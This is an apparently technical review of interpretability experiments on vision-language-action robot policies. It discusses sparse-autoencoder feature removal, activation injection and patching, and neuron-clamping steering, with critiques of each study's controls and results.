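The signal from another rollout is a useful control because it has a realistic size and structure but belongs to the wrong situation. Only 1.5 of the 3.7 points depend on having the signal from the right rollout. Researchers could test an SAE feature the same way, by replacing its scores with those from a different rollout. If success fell as much as it does after removal, the policy would depend on the feature having the right value at the right moment, not just a typical amount of activity.

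Results from language models also give little reason to assume that SAE directions are generally better. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) compares single SAE features with differences in means as ways to make models follow instructions better. Some SAE features did slightly worse than the difference in means, while another did better than both the difference in means and the written instruction.

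### Does the feature serve one task?

A feature selected for its activity during one event may also matter on other tasks. To test this, Jin and colleagues sampled 30 events from LIBERO-10 for each policy and took the highest-scoring feature for each event. They suppressed it on the task that contained the event (the target) and on a different task (off-target), using 15 starting scenes per task. In OpenVLA they removed the feature completely. In π0.5's action expert they instead suppressed it at layer 11 with α = 0.7, because complete removal there would have reduced success to zero on both tasks and hidden any difference.

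The first version of their OpenVLA test contained an error in how it matched tasks. These are the corrected figures, which support the same conclusion as before:

| Policy | Target: unedited → edited | Drop | Off-target: unedited → edited | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 55.3% → 37.6% | 17.8 points | 57.6% → 40.2% | 17.3 points |
| π0.5 action expert | 94.7% → 70.7% | 24.0 points | 97.6% → 70.7% | 26.9 points |

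Success fell about as much on off-target tasks as on target tasks. If the features served only their target tasks, the off-target drops would be close to zero. The 95% confidence interval for the target drop minus the off-target drop is −6.0 to 6.9 points in OpenVLA and −7.3 to 1.6 points in π0.5.

A few features could still be specialized despite these averages. Suppose that for 3 of the 30 OpenVLA features, editing the feature lowered success by 40 points more on its own task than on the other task, and that for the remaining 27 the two drops were equal. The average difference would be only 4 points, well within the interval.

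The selection method may also favor general features. In OpenVLA, a few features scored highly for many events, so the highest-scoring feature for one event will often score highly for others. In the action expert, high-scoring features varied more between events at layer 17 than at earlier layers, so a test at layer 17 might be more likely to find specialized features than this one at layer 11.

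Jin and colleagues suggest that many of the features contribute to movements common to several tasks, such as reaching, grasping and releasing. This is plausible because nearly every LIBERO task requires those movements. But equal drops would also occur if the edits disturbed the arm regardless of what the features represented. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding random edits of equal size to the target and off-target test, or by suppressing a feature only during the grasp and seeing whether only the grasp fails.

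### Can the feature produce the behavior?

A policy may need a feature for a behavior even though the feature can't produce that behavior by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) therefore recommends both removing a component from a run where the behavior occurs and restoring it in a run where the behavior is missing.

Jin and colleagues mostly tested removing features. They state that their results "do not establish that the feature alone produces its assigned behavior". When they gave the robot an unrelated instruction and amplified a feature associated with lifting a bowl, the robot didn't lift the bowl higher than in unedited rollouts.

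Grant and colleagues ran a restoration test on π0.5's backbone. They used LIBERO-Goal, where the same scene allows ten different tasks, and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. To find a direction for a task, they recorded three rollouts with the real instruction and three with the filler, then averaged the difference between the activations at the instruction's positions. They added this direction at layer 2 while the robot ran with the filler:

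| Condition | Rollouts that completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler and the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler and a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler and another task's direction | 2 of 150 |
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |

This experiment is stronger than a removal test because it tests several of the claims at once. The random direction shows that the size of the edit alone doesn't explain the effect, and the other task's direction shows that the effect is specific to the task. The task's own direction worked for nine of the ten tasks.

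The direction only selects a task that the policy has already learned, in a scene where it has trained, and the rest of the policy produces the movements. The direction is also an average difference between activations, which may combine many SAE features. When Grant and colleagues built a direction from 32 SAE features at layer 5, the robot completed the task in 64 of 150 rollouts, compared with 74 for the original direction at that layer. The test therefore shows that a group of features can select a task, but not that a single feature can.

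One direction isn't always enough. In SmolVLA, a single direction for the whole instruction never worked in 150 rollouts, but adding a separate difference at each position in the instruction worked in 26 of 50.

The π0.5 result also shows why researchers shouldn't dismiss a site because removing features there has little effect. At layer 5 of the backbone, removing a single top-ranked feature lowered task success by one point or less on average, whichever ranking had selected it. Yet adding the right direction at the same layer determined the robot's task in about half of the rollouts.

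### What a success rate misses

A rollout counts as a success if the robot completes the task, whatever path it takes. To look for changes that success rates don't capture, Jin and colleagues compared the gripper's path in edited and unedited OpenVLA rollouts from the same starting scenes on LIBERO-Spatial. Across 250 pairs of rollouts for each group of features, removing event-aligned features shifted the path by 5.37 cm more than removing random ones (95% confidence interval 4.69 to 6.09 cm).

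Part of that difference comes from failures, since a robot that drops the bowl or stops moving leaves the original path. Comparing only pairs where both rollouts succeeded is more informative. In those pairs, removing an event-aligned feature shifted the path by an average of 4.47 cm, while removing a random one shifted it by 1.84 cm. These shifts don't affect the success rate, because all of these rollouts succeeded.

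The comparison has two weaknesses. The random features are again a weak control, because most are rarely active. The successful pairs in the two groups may also come from different scenes. If removing event-aligned features causes failures mainly in difficult scenes, the remaining successes come mostly from easy ones, where the path may also shift less. In that case, 4.47 cm would understate the effect.

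A success rate also counts every failed rollout the same, regardless of how the robot failed. In Jin and colleagues' examples, removing some features made OpenVLA miss the object or close the gripper at the wrong time. Removing feature 16646 while the robot was turning on a stove made the arm swing much farther than usual. A missed object might mean that the policy has lost information about where the object is, while a wild swing suggests a more general loss of control.

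### Why no effect is also ambiguous

Removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the cases Grant and colleagues tested, depending on the policy. They attribute this to redundancy, where several features provide the same information.

Suppose features A and B both become active when the gripper surrounds a bowl, and the gripper closes if either one is active. Removing only one changes nothing because the other still closes the gripper. A researcher who tests them separately would conclude that neither matters, but removing both would stop the robot from grasping the bowl.

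*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination and argues that methods which edit one component at a time will systematically miss such causes. It distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which a backup becomes important only after the main component is gone. Backups are easier to find because a researcher who already knows that feature A matters can keep A switched off and test which other features now have an effect. With overdetermination, removing one feature at a time doesn't reveal any of the causes, so the researcher has to search through sets of features.

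Testing every pair of features quickly becomes impractical. OpenVLA's layer 31 has about 2,600 active features, which form almost 3.4 million pairs. At 50 rollouts per pair, testing them all on one LIBERO suite would take about 169 million rollouts and would still miss information that three features share.

Redundancy is only one possible reason for seeing no effect. Others include:

- The feature was inactive during the task, so the hook changed nothing.
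- The SAE captured only part of the information, and the policy used the rest.
- The robot moved differently but still succeeded.
- The policy doesn't use the feature for this task.

The researcher can check the first by recording the size of the edit, and the third by comparing paths. The others are harder to separate, even when a feature closely matches a concept. In π0.5's action expert, Grant and colleagues found a feature that was active in all seven LIBERO-10 tasks they associated with putting something somewhere, and in none of the other three. There are only 1,024 ways for a feature to be active or inactive across ten tasks, and each SAE has thousands of features, so some could match a concept's tasks by coincidence.

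The range from 28% to 92% may also reflect how often each policy succeeds without an edit. Suppose an edit does nothing, and "no effect" means that the measured success rate stayed exactly the same. If a policy succeeds 99% of the time, two independent sets of ten rollouts will have the same number of successes about 83% of the time. If it succeeds 67% of the time, that falls to about 19%. SmolVLA has the lowest normal success rate of the five policies, at 67%, and the lowest share of removals with no effect, at 28%, so its low share doesn't show that it has less redundancy than the others.

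Looking for redundancy by removing features in groups takes fewer tests than removing every pair. But as with the 16 features removed from π0.5's backbone, the policy may fail just because the edit is large. So each group removal needs its own comparison with edits of the same size along other directions.

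## Replacing whole activations to test what the policy has learned

A feature that seems to represent a basket could instead represent the spot where the basket always stood in training. Removing the feature makes the arm miss the basket in either case, so the drop in success doesn't show which one the feature represents.

Grant and colleagues use a more drastic test called activation injection. They replace all the activations at a chosen layer with ones recorded during a different task, then watch where the arm goes. If it moves to where the object was in the recorded task, the recorded activations seem to contain a movement to that place rather than a general skill such as "pick up the object".

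### How activation injection works

The procedure has four steps:

1. The robot carries out task A, and the researchers save the activations at the chosen layers at every step.
2. The robot starts task B, with B's scene and B's instruction.
3. At each step, a hook overwrites the new activations with those saved at the same step of task A.
4. The researchers compare the robot's movements with ordinary rollouts of A and B.

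In their main test on π0.5, they overwrote the outputs of layers 16 and 17, the last two layers of the action expert.

To measure which task the robot followed, they use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For each injected rollout, they calculate

Δ = (similarity to task A) − (similarity to task B)

If Δ is above 0.05, the rollout followed the recorded task, and if it is below −0.05, it followed the instructed one. Anything in between is a tie. The override rate is the share of non-tied rollouts that followed the recorded task. For example, a rollout with similarities of 0.55 and 0.15 counts as an override, while one with 0.42 and 0.40 is a tie.

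Leaving out ties can make the effect look more consistent than it is. OpenVLA-OFT has an override rate of 96.4%, but about a fifth of its rollouts were ties. Grant and colleagues therefore also report the share of all rollouts in which Δ was above zero:

| Policy | Rollouts | Closer to the recorded task | Ties | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 0.3% | direction of the actions |
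| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 77.9% | 20.9% | direction of the actions |
| X-VLA | 2,907 | 52.8% | 32.7% | gripper velocity |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | none | one verdict per rollout |
| GR00T N1.5 | 180 | 6.7% | 5.6% | gripper velocity |

Only π0.5 followed the recorded task almost every time. SmolVLA's 52.1% has a 95% confidence interval of 48.4% to 55.7%, so its true rate may be no higher than 50%.

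The result for GR00T depends heavily on how it is measured. Grant and colleagues also report an override rate of 57.0% for GR00T over 270 rollouts, ranging from 85.6% on LIBERO-Goal to 33.3% on longer tasks. Ties are too rare to explain the gap between 57.0% and 6.7%, so it must come from the different measure or the different set of rollouts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, similarly found that the choice of metric could change which parts of a language model seemed important.

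The measure is also coarse. In a smaller test on π0.5, Grant and colleagues shuffled the steps of the recording before injecting them. The robot still counted as following the recorded task in 87% of 54 rollouts, compared with 100% when the steps were in order. A shuffled recording is unlikely to complete the task, so a high override rate means only that the arm moved in roughly the right directions.

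When they compared the shape of the whole path instead, 87% of 338 rollouts were closer to the recorded task. On LIBERO-10 the figure was only 46%. They attribute this partly to injected rollouts being cut short.

### The tests on a physical arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm. They trained π0.5 on 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded in 76% of unedited rollouts. They then chose one pair of tasks and injected each task's activations while the robot had the other task's instruction.

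The arm followed the recorded task in all 26 rollouts in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other. The second task involved a soft toy that was hard to grip, but the arm at least began by reaching for it in all 26 rollouts. Almost no rollouts followed the recorded task when the researchers injected nothing or a random vector of the same size. The random vector made the arm move incoherently.

They then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm before injecting the activations. In 50 of 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper on nothing. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly but in the wrong color order. The grasp failed even when an object was moved by only about a centimetre.

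Grant and colleagues call this a coordinate-bound motor program, a sequence of movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace. But when they gave the robot the recorded task's instruction without injecting any activations, it reached the moved object. So without injection, the policy could use its cameras to adjust to the object's position.

### Does overwriting the last layers decide the result in advance?

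After layer 17, the action expert only has to convert its activations into the direction v, which updates the action chunk. If the hook replaces layer 17's output for every action token, v will be the recorded one, whatever the cameras show. (Replacing layer 16 as well makes no difference, because the hook overwrites everything that layer 17 computes from it.)

The only thing left that can change the action is the random noise from which the chunk starts. Let V be the sum of the ten recorded updates. The recorded rollout started from noise ε_A and produced the action

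a_A = ε_A + V

The new rollout starts from different noise, ε_B, and receives the same updates, so it produces

ε_B + V = a_A + (ε_B − ε_A)

For example, a joint angle in the recording might start at 1.0, receive updates that add up to −0.8 and end at 0.2. If the new rollout starts at −0.5, the same updates take it to −1.3. Normally, the network would recompute v and move the angle back toward a sensible value, but the injection prevents that.

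On the physical arm, this leftover noise weakened the effect and made the gripper commands too large. Grant and colleagues fixed this by reusing the noise from the recording, so that ε_B equals ε_A and the output is a_A. They confirmed in simulation that the action matched the recorded one exactly. With fresh noise, the errors in two draws were 2.18 and 3.73, for an action of length 1.03.

The main simulation runs used fresh noise, but their high override rate is still understandable. Random errors point in all directions and partly cancel over a rollout, while the recorded movement does not cancel.

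So on the UR10e, activation injection amounts to playing back recorded commands. A robot with no policy would also close its gripper on empty air if someone moved the object and replayed the same commands. The 50 out of 50 result is therefore very weak evidence about whether π0.5 has learned objects or places.

In the simulated control, random directions left π0.5 closer to the recorded task in 45.5% of 200 rollouts, about what chance would give. This rules out the possibility that any large disturbance makes the robot fall back on a familiar movement. But the objection still stands, because recorded activations that simply contain the recorded motion should also do better than random ones.

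The same problem affects a test of the amount of training data. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations and got an override in 54 of 54 rollouts each time. They conclude that a shortage of demonstrations doesn't cause the effect. But if the injection determines the motion, we'd expect the same result however the policy was trained.

### Injecting at half strength and at other layers

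A weaker injection leaves the policy some control over the output. Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and current activations at layers 16 and 17 in different proportions, with 35 rollouts for each:

| Share of recorded activation | Followed the recorded task | Completed the instructed task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 34 |
| 25% | 4 | 19 |
| 50% | 34 | 3 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 |
| 100% | 35 | 4 |

At a 50% mix, the robot already follows the recorded motion almost every time. But the hook mixes in the recording at two layers, so if layer 17 passed on its input unchanged, the output would be 75% recorded at a 50% mix and about 44% recorded at a 25% mix. The switch between 25% and 50% is therefore roughly what we'd expect if the robot simply followed whichever motion made up more than half of the output. The test shows that a partial injection is enough, but the injection acts too close to the output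 to reveal how the policy chooses a movement.

Injecting at an earlier layer of π0.5's expert would be a better test, because later layers could still read the current scene from the backbone's stored keys and values. Grant and colleagues injected only at layer 16 on LIBERO-Goal, which leaves just one later layer that can do this, and success on the instructed task fell to 1.3%. That drop doesn't show which path the arm took, because giving the robot the other task's instruction, with no injection, also reduced success on the original task, from 91.5% to zero.

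For each pair of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT ran one rollout with activations injected at layer 0, 8, 16, 24 or the last layer, and one with activations injected at every layer. The override rate was between 91% and 100% in each LIBERO suite, so the effect can't come from the last layer alone.

The objection applies even here. OpenVLA-OFT processes images, instruction and actions in a single transformer. If the hook replaces a layer's output at every token, it also replaces all the policy's information about the current scene, so the later layers can only repeat the recorded computation. The copying may be imperfect in practice, because injecting recordings from normal rollouts into rollouts with an empty instruction restored success to only 14% to 15%.

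### Replacing only the instruction

A more informative test replaces a small part of the activations and leaves the policy to work out the motion from the current images. Grant and colleagues did this in the experiment described earlier, in which they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler. Besides adding a single direction, they tried overwriting the activations at the instruction's positions with their average under the real instruction. In three other policies, they added the average difference separately at each position. The table shows how many rollouts completed the chosen task:

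| Policy | Edit | Filler, no edit | Filler with edit | Real instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | overwrite | 12 of 150 | 137 of 150 | 139 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | overwrite | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| GR00T N1.5 | add difference | 3 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| X-VLA | add difference | 2 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 86 of 90 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | add difference | 6 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

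In π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T, the edit worked about as well as the real instruction. The hook didn't edit the action tokens, so it couldn't set the motion directly. The activations at the instruction's positions must therefore contain enough information to select a task.

This is good evidence about where the policies store the task, but the recordings came from the same scene, so the test doesn't separate objects from places. The edit also had no competing instruction to overcome. In OpenVLA-OFT, editing the whole sequence barely helped, and it's unclear why.

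### What the backbone and the action expert contribute

Injecting activations into only one part of a policy can show what that part does. Grant and colleagues injected activations from another task into π0.5. The arm went to the wrong place when they injected into the action expert, and stalled until the time limit when they injected into the backbone. They interpret this to mean that the backbone represents the goal and the action expert represents the movement.

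They extend this interpretation to SmolVLA and GR00T and suggest using it to diagnose failures. If a robot moves confidently to the wrong location, the fault is probably in the expert, and if it never commits to a movement, the fault is probably in the backbone. In SmolVLA, the two components differ in degree. On 732 pairs of tasks from MetaWorld, another simulation benchmark, 15.8% of injections into the expert produced movement like the recorded task, compared with 9.0% for the backbone.

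This split may again come partly from distance to the output. Overwriting the expert's last layers sets the motion directly. Overwriting the backbone leaves the expert working but gives it information about a scene that doesn't match the robot's own position. The expert could respond to that mismatch by stalling, whatever the backbone represents.

Linear probes, simple models trained to read information from activations, support a milder version of the claim. In SmolVLA, probes on the expert recovered 58% of the available information about the robot's state ten steps ahead, while probes on the backbone recovered 13%. In π0.5, a probe could identify the task with up to 76% accuracy from the backbone and 66% from the expert, so the expert also contains much of the information about the goal.

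Grant and colleagues also tried to separate goal from movement within layer 17 of the expert. They replaced the values of only 20 of its 1,024 neurons, the ones that best distinguished the tasks, with values from another task. The robot still completed its original task every time on three of five task pairs, and in 67% of rollouts on a fourth. They take this as evidence that goal and movement are separate. But replacing 15 neurons associated with movement did equally little harm. Both edits may have been too small to matter, so the test is weak evidence for a separation.

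### Evidence about places without injection

Ordinary rollouts give better evidence that policies depend on fixed positions. On one LIBERO-10 task, π0.5 failed in all 25 starting scenes in a consecutive series, but succeeded in 23 and 20 of the 25 scenes in the series on either side. X-VLA and SmolVLA also failed in the same 25 scenes, but OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 23 of them, so they weren't impossible.

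This and the steep drops when researchers move LIBERO objects suggest that some policies work only near certain layouts. But a policy might still use the basket's location and estimate it poorly when the basket is in an unfamiliar position, so the evidence doesn't prove that these policies ignore the object.

It's also unclear whether the policy would represent a "place" as a position relative to the robot's base or to the rest of the scene. Grant and colleagues note that moving the entire scene without changing its layout would distinguish the two, but they haven't tried it.

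### How much the instruction matters

The workshop version of the study claimed that "vision completely dominates language". Grant and colleagues had found that π0.5 did about as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one, and that injecting recorded activations into those rollouts produced almost identical actions.

The later results are less extreme, since π0.5 rarely succeeded on LIBERO-Goal with an empty instruction. Injecting recorded backbone activations recovered 88% of the lost success. But Grant and colleagues recorded these activations with the correct instruction, so the activations contained information about the words as well as the images. So the recovery can't show that vision alone is enough.

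Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined language more closely in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 random steps from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changed the instruction in five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym, such as "mug" with "cup"
- replacing it with a broader term, such as "mug" with "drinking vessel"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
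- naming an object that isn't in the scene, such as a trombone
- deleting the whole instruction

They used activation patching, which is similar to activation injection but works on a single prediction, with no robot moving. The policy first processes the correct instruction and then the changed one. On a third pass, again with the changed instruction, the researchers restore the original activation at one layer. The effect of that layer is

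effect = error after restoring − error with the changed instruction

where the error is the squared difference between the predicted v and the one that would lead to the demonstrated action. If the changed instruction gives an error of 0.30 and restoring layer 1 reduces it to 0.22, the effect is −0.08.

Activation patching takes a separate pass for every layer, so the researchers first used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all layers from the gradient (how quickly the error changes as each activation changes). They then checked selected layers with activation patching.

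Both policies responded little to synonyms, broader terms or absent objects, and more to an empty instruction or a reversed direction. π0.5 was slightly more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and rose and fell regularly, matching the layers where the policy reads from the backbone. In π0.5, the effects were strongest in the earliest layers and some later ones.

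The details for π0.5 are uncertain because the shortcut's estimates barely correlated with the measured effects (0.09, compared with 0.95 in GR00T). For reversed directions, activation patching found large negative effects at four π0.5 layers where the shortcut had predicted almost none. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns of this kind of problem, in which tools designed for language models give plausible numbers that no longer mean the same thing in a VLA.

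The sign of the effects is also hard to interpret. Under the formula, a negative value means that restoring the correct instruction's activation reduced the error, but Wulff and Cangelosi explain negative values in the last layers as cases where the changed instruction helped.

Measuring error against the demonstration can show that the instruction affects an action, but not that the policy understood it. If "left" is changed to "right" in the instruction and the policy correctly turns right, the error rises because the demonstration went left. LIBERO-10 may also understate the role of language, since π0.5 completes more than half of the tasks with an empty instruction. To test understanding, researchers would need to run complete rollouts and check whether the robot follows the changed instruction.

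## Using feature edits to change how the robot moves

If a feature affects how high an arm lifts a bowl, a researcher might edit it to make the arm lift higher without retraining the policy. Editing activations to produce a chosen change in behavior is called steering. Steering is a stricter test of a feature than removal, which only has to make something go wrong. The edit must change one aspect of the motion and still leave the robot able to finish its task.

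### Choosing neurons by their words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steer with neurons inside the MLP of a transformer layer. The MLP first computes a long list of weights from the token's activation. It then uses them to add up fixed vectors, one per neuron:

MLP output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Each neuron's vector w stays fixed after training. The researchers use the model's vocabulary matrix to find the words that each vector promotes most. They pick a few neurons whose words match the change they want, such as "slow" or "up". They then clamp these neurons by setting their weights to a fixed number α, whatever the policy computed. If a neuron's weight is 0.3 and α is 10, the edit adds 9.7 times its vector. Unlike scaling an SAE feature, clamping also works on inactive neurons. It requires no SAE or robot recordings.

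A neuron's top words are a loose guide to its role. Of the six neurons the researchers chose for "low", one has both "low" and "high" among its top words, and another has "low", "medium" and "high". These two neurons may relate more to levels in general than to low ones. Three of the six neurons in the "slow" group promote "safe" instead.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues clamped 10 or 20 neurons in OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, with ten rollouts on each of the ten tasks. Clamping "fast" neurons made the gripper move 27.7% farther on average than clamping "slow" ones. Effect sizes (the difference divided by the standard deviation) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the gripper seems to have moved slightly less with the "fast" neurons in at least one configuration.

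The 27.7% compares two edits with each other, so it doesn't show whether one made the arm faster or the other made it slower. The study reports no success rates for these rollouts, and the arm may have traveled farther because it swung past its target.

The effect also depended on which layers were edited. Editing "up" neurons in the first half of the layers produced an average displacement of 0.007, compared with 0.086 for the second half and 0.098 for all layers (the study gives no unit). In the SAE reconstructions, by contrast, changes to OpenVLA's early layers did the most damage. But disturbing a robot is easier than moving it in a chosen direction, and the early layers may have no neurons that push the arm upward.

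### Steering a physical arm

Häon and colleagues also tested a UR5 arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that, like OpenVLA, outputs action tokens. They trained the policy on 75 demonstrations of putting a toy penguin in a basket. The demonstrators lifted the penguin low in 25, to a medium height in 25 and high in 25, but the instruction was always "place penguin in basket", so it didn't specify the height.

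The researchers clamped six neurons at 10 and ran ten rollouts per condition. Clamping the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while clamping the "high" neurons produced paths much like the unedited ones. Clamping six random neurons had little effect, and adding "low" to the instruction had less effect than clamping the "low" neurons. This is reasonable evidence that the choice of neurons mattered, though the comparison used only one set of random neurons.

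A second test used 120 demonstrations of moving a toy seal at three speeds. At each step, the computer calculated the next action under every condition, but the arm carried out only the unedited one. Editing the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements, while editing the "fast" neurons again produced movements similar to those with no edit. Since the arm never executed the slower actions, the test can't show whether it would have completed the task with them.

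### Why the method did not work on another arm

The later test by Jin and colleagues, with red and yellow chips, used the same method but differed in several ways:

| | Häon and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
| Intended change | height or speed | which color the arm approaches |
| Instruction during steering | the one used in training | "Approach the chips" |
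| Measurement | highest point, or distance moved per step | closest distance to yellow minus closest distance to red |
| Neurons and strength | six, at 10 | six, at 10 |
| Rollouts per condition | 10 | 10 |
| Result | "low" and "slow" differed from random neurons | both colors overlapped with random directions |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because two of the four edits on the UR5 also had little visible effect, and one of the two that worked changed only actions that the arm didn't carry out. The clearest closed-loop success is therefore one edit, "low", in ten rollouts.

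The policies' different architectures may explain the remaining difference. In π0-FAST, the edited neurons belong to the same transformer that outputs the action tokens, whereas in π0.5 they belong to the backbone, so the edit can influence the motion only through the stored keys and values.

The type of change may matter more. The robot's path can be lowered regardless of where the basket is, but approaching the red chips requires the policy to connect "red" with a place in the image. Clamping a neuron applies the same value to every token it edits, so it can't distinguish the red chips from the yellow ones.

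The training data could also have made height easier to steer. The instruction didn't specify the height, so the policy had to choose one of three, and a modest edit might have been enough to change the choice. In Jin and colleagues' setup, the instruction normally specified the color. Both experiments used a strength of 10, but the same number can be a large change in one policy and a small one in another. Training π0.5 on the penguin demonstrations and clamping its "low" neurons would separate the effect of the policy from that of the task.

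### Building a direction from contrasting inputs

Khan, Boskov and colleagues, in *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions*, start from examples of an action. They collect pairs of similar scenes with the same kind of instruction, where the policy should open the gripper in one and close it in the other. An SAE gives the feature scores for both, and the researchers average the differences over all pairs:

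v = average of (scores for "open" − scores for "close")

While the robot runs, they add αv to the current scores and decode the result. Subtracting it should push the gripper toward closing.

Suppose feature A scores 4 in the "open" scenes and 0 in the "close" scenes, while feature B scores 1 and 0 because the arm happens to be lower in the "open" scenes. The direction is then (4, 1), so an edit meant to open the gripper also increases a feature linked to a low arm. Averaging over more pairs removes accidental differences like this one, but not differences that recur in every pair.

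The researchers tested a policy similar to Magma, a VLA built on the language model Llama 3, on the task "put carrot on plate" in the simulator SimplerEnv. When they edited layer 25 at the final action token, the gripper spent more time open, and feature 4909 was one of the main contributors. Amplifying this feature alone also changed the scores of many other features.

The evidence is weak. Khan and colleagues don't report the number of rollouts, the success rate or a comparison with a random direction. Their SAE came from a public library and had been fitted to the original language model, so its features may describe the robot policy poorly. They also used replacement write-back, so the SAE's errors could have caused some of the change. More time with the gripper open doesn't show useful control either, because the gripper has to close to carry a carrot.

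### Looking for features that recur across tasks

A feature learned from one demonstration is unlikely to help with a new task. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, therefore try to separate general features, which respond to an event such as a grasp in many scenes, from memorized ones, which respond to a few particular episodes. They calculate four statistics from recordings:

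- **Coverage (c):** the share of episodes in which the feature becomes active
- **Onsets (o):** how many times it switches on in an episode where it is active
- **Peak (p):** its average highest activation in those episodes
- **Run length (r):** how long a typical burst of activity lasts, as a share of the episode

They labeled 15 general and 15 memorized features by hand and fitted a classifier to them. For policies trained on LIBERO, the probability that a feature is general is

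P = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52p − 0.36r)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A feature that switches on three times per episode, appears in 90% of episodes, peaks at 0.5 and stays on for a tenth of the episode gets P = 0.96. One that switches on once, appears in 5% of episodes, has the same peak and stays on for 80% of the episode gets 0.10.

The classifier labeled 97% of the features in π0.5's backbone as memorized. In a π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of recordings from physical robots, the share was 89%. A lower share is plausible for DROID because its tasks are far more varied, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the researchers fitted a separate classifier for each dataset. They also left ambiguous features out of the 30 examples. They acknowledge that a general feature can count as memorized just because the event it represents occurs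 in few episodes.

To steer with a feature, Swann and colleagues add its direction to every token, whatever its current score:

h' = h + αdᵢ

Two general features from layer 5 of π0.5's backbone were tested in LIBERO, on three tasks each, by adding them starting at the tenth step of the rollout. Feature 128 is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. Adding this feature made the robot move to the object and hover there without picking it up. Feature 1902 is normally active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding this feature made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, and in one task the robot pushed the basket out of the way.

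These results match what the recordings suggested about both features, which is better evidence of what the features do than a drop in success would be. Adding a direction at layer 5 changed what the robot did, as in Grant and colleagues' test with filler instructions, even though removing a single feature at that layer rarely matters.

The main text describes example paths but gives no success rates or comparison with random directions, so it's hard to say how reliable the effect is. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear pattern in recordings had weak or unpredictable effects when used for steering. Memorized features sometimes pushed the arm in one direction and sometimes seemed to replay a memorized movement. All the reported steering tests ran in LIBERO's simulator, and the researchers examined the DROID features through recordings.

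### Features with more than one dimension

All the methods above treat a feature as a single direction, which can only become stronger or weaker. The position of a gripper varies in three dimensions, so an SAE has to divide it among several features, each covering part of the range. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) instead describes features as blocks of three numbers. A block's contribution to the activation is

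z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃

and the network keeps or discards all three numbers together. The length of (z₁, z₂, z₃) measures how strongly the feature is present, and its direction can distinguish variants, such as an open gripper from a closed one.

The researchers compared blocks with ordinary SAE features in MolmoAct2, an open-source VLA. They trained both on about 52 million activations and allowed both 63 active numbers at a time, as 21 blocks or 63 single features. In each test scene, two objects stood at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one of them, and the edit was meant to send the arm to the other. They edited three places:

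- **The object's name, at layer 3.** They replaced the chosen features' values with those from the instruction that names the other object.
- **The image, at layer 7.** They replaced the values at 63 image tokens with those from a mirrored scene, where the objects have swapped places.
- **The token from which the policy reads the action, at layer 23.** They added one fixed vector to represent a different target position.

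They first replaced the whole activation, to find out how far a complete edit would move the arm. Then they added features one at a time until the edit achieved at least 75% of that effect, and dropped any that turned out to be unnecessary. Finally, they tested the chosen features under conditions not used in the search, such as the mirrored layout. The score is

R = 100 × (s · p)/(p · p)

where s is the shift in the arm's predicted endpoint after the feature edit, p is the shift after replacing the whole activation, and the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If the full replacement moves the endpoint by (10, 0) cm and the feature edit moves it by (8, 3) cm, R is 80%. The sideways error of 3 cm doesn't lower the score.

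These are the averages over 52 combinations of scene and instruction:

| Place of the edit | Blocks needed | Numbers in those blocks | R with blocks | SAE features needed | R with SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | 2.15 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.40 | 61.2 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Action token | 1.00 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks required fewer features for the first two edits, but each block has three numbers that can change. Measured by how many numbers could change, the SAE edits were smaller in all three places, and the SAE did clearly better on the image. Blocks may still be easier for a person to interpret, since related variation stays in one feature.

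Blocks had a clearer advantage in closed loop. The researchers told the robot to put one object in a basket and edited the object's name throughout the rollout, with 60 trials per method across three pairs of objects:

| Result | SAE features | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the other object | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Grasped it | 50 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Put it in the basket | 45 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

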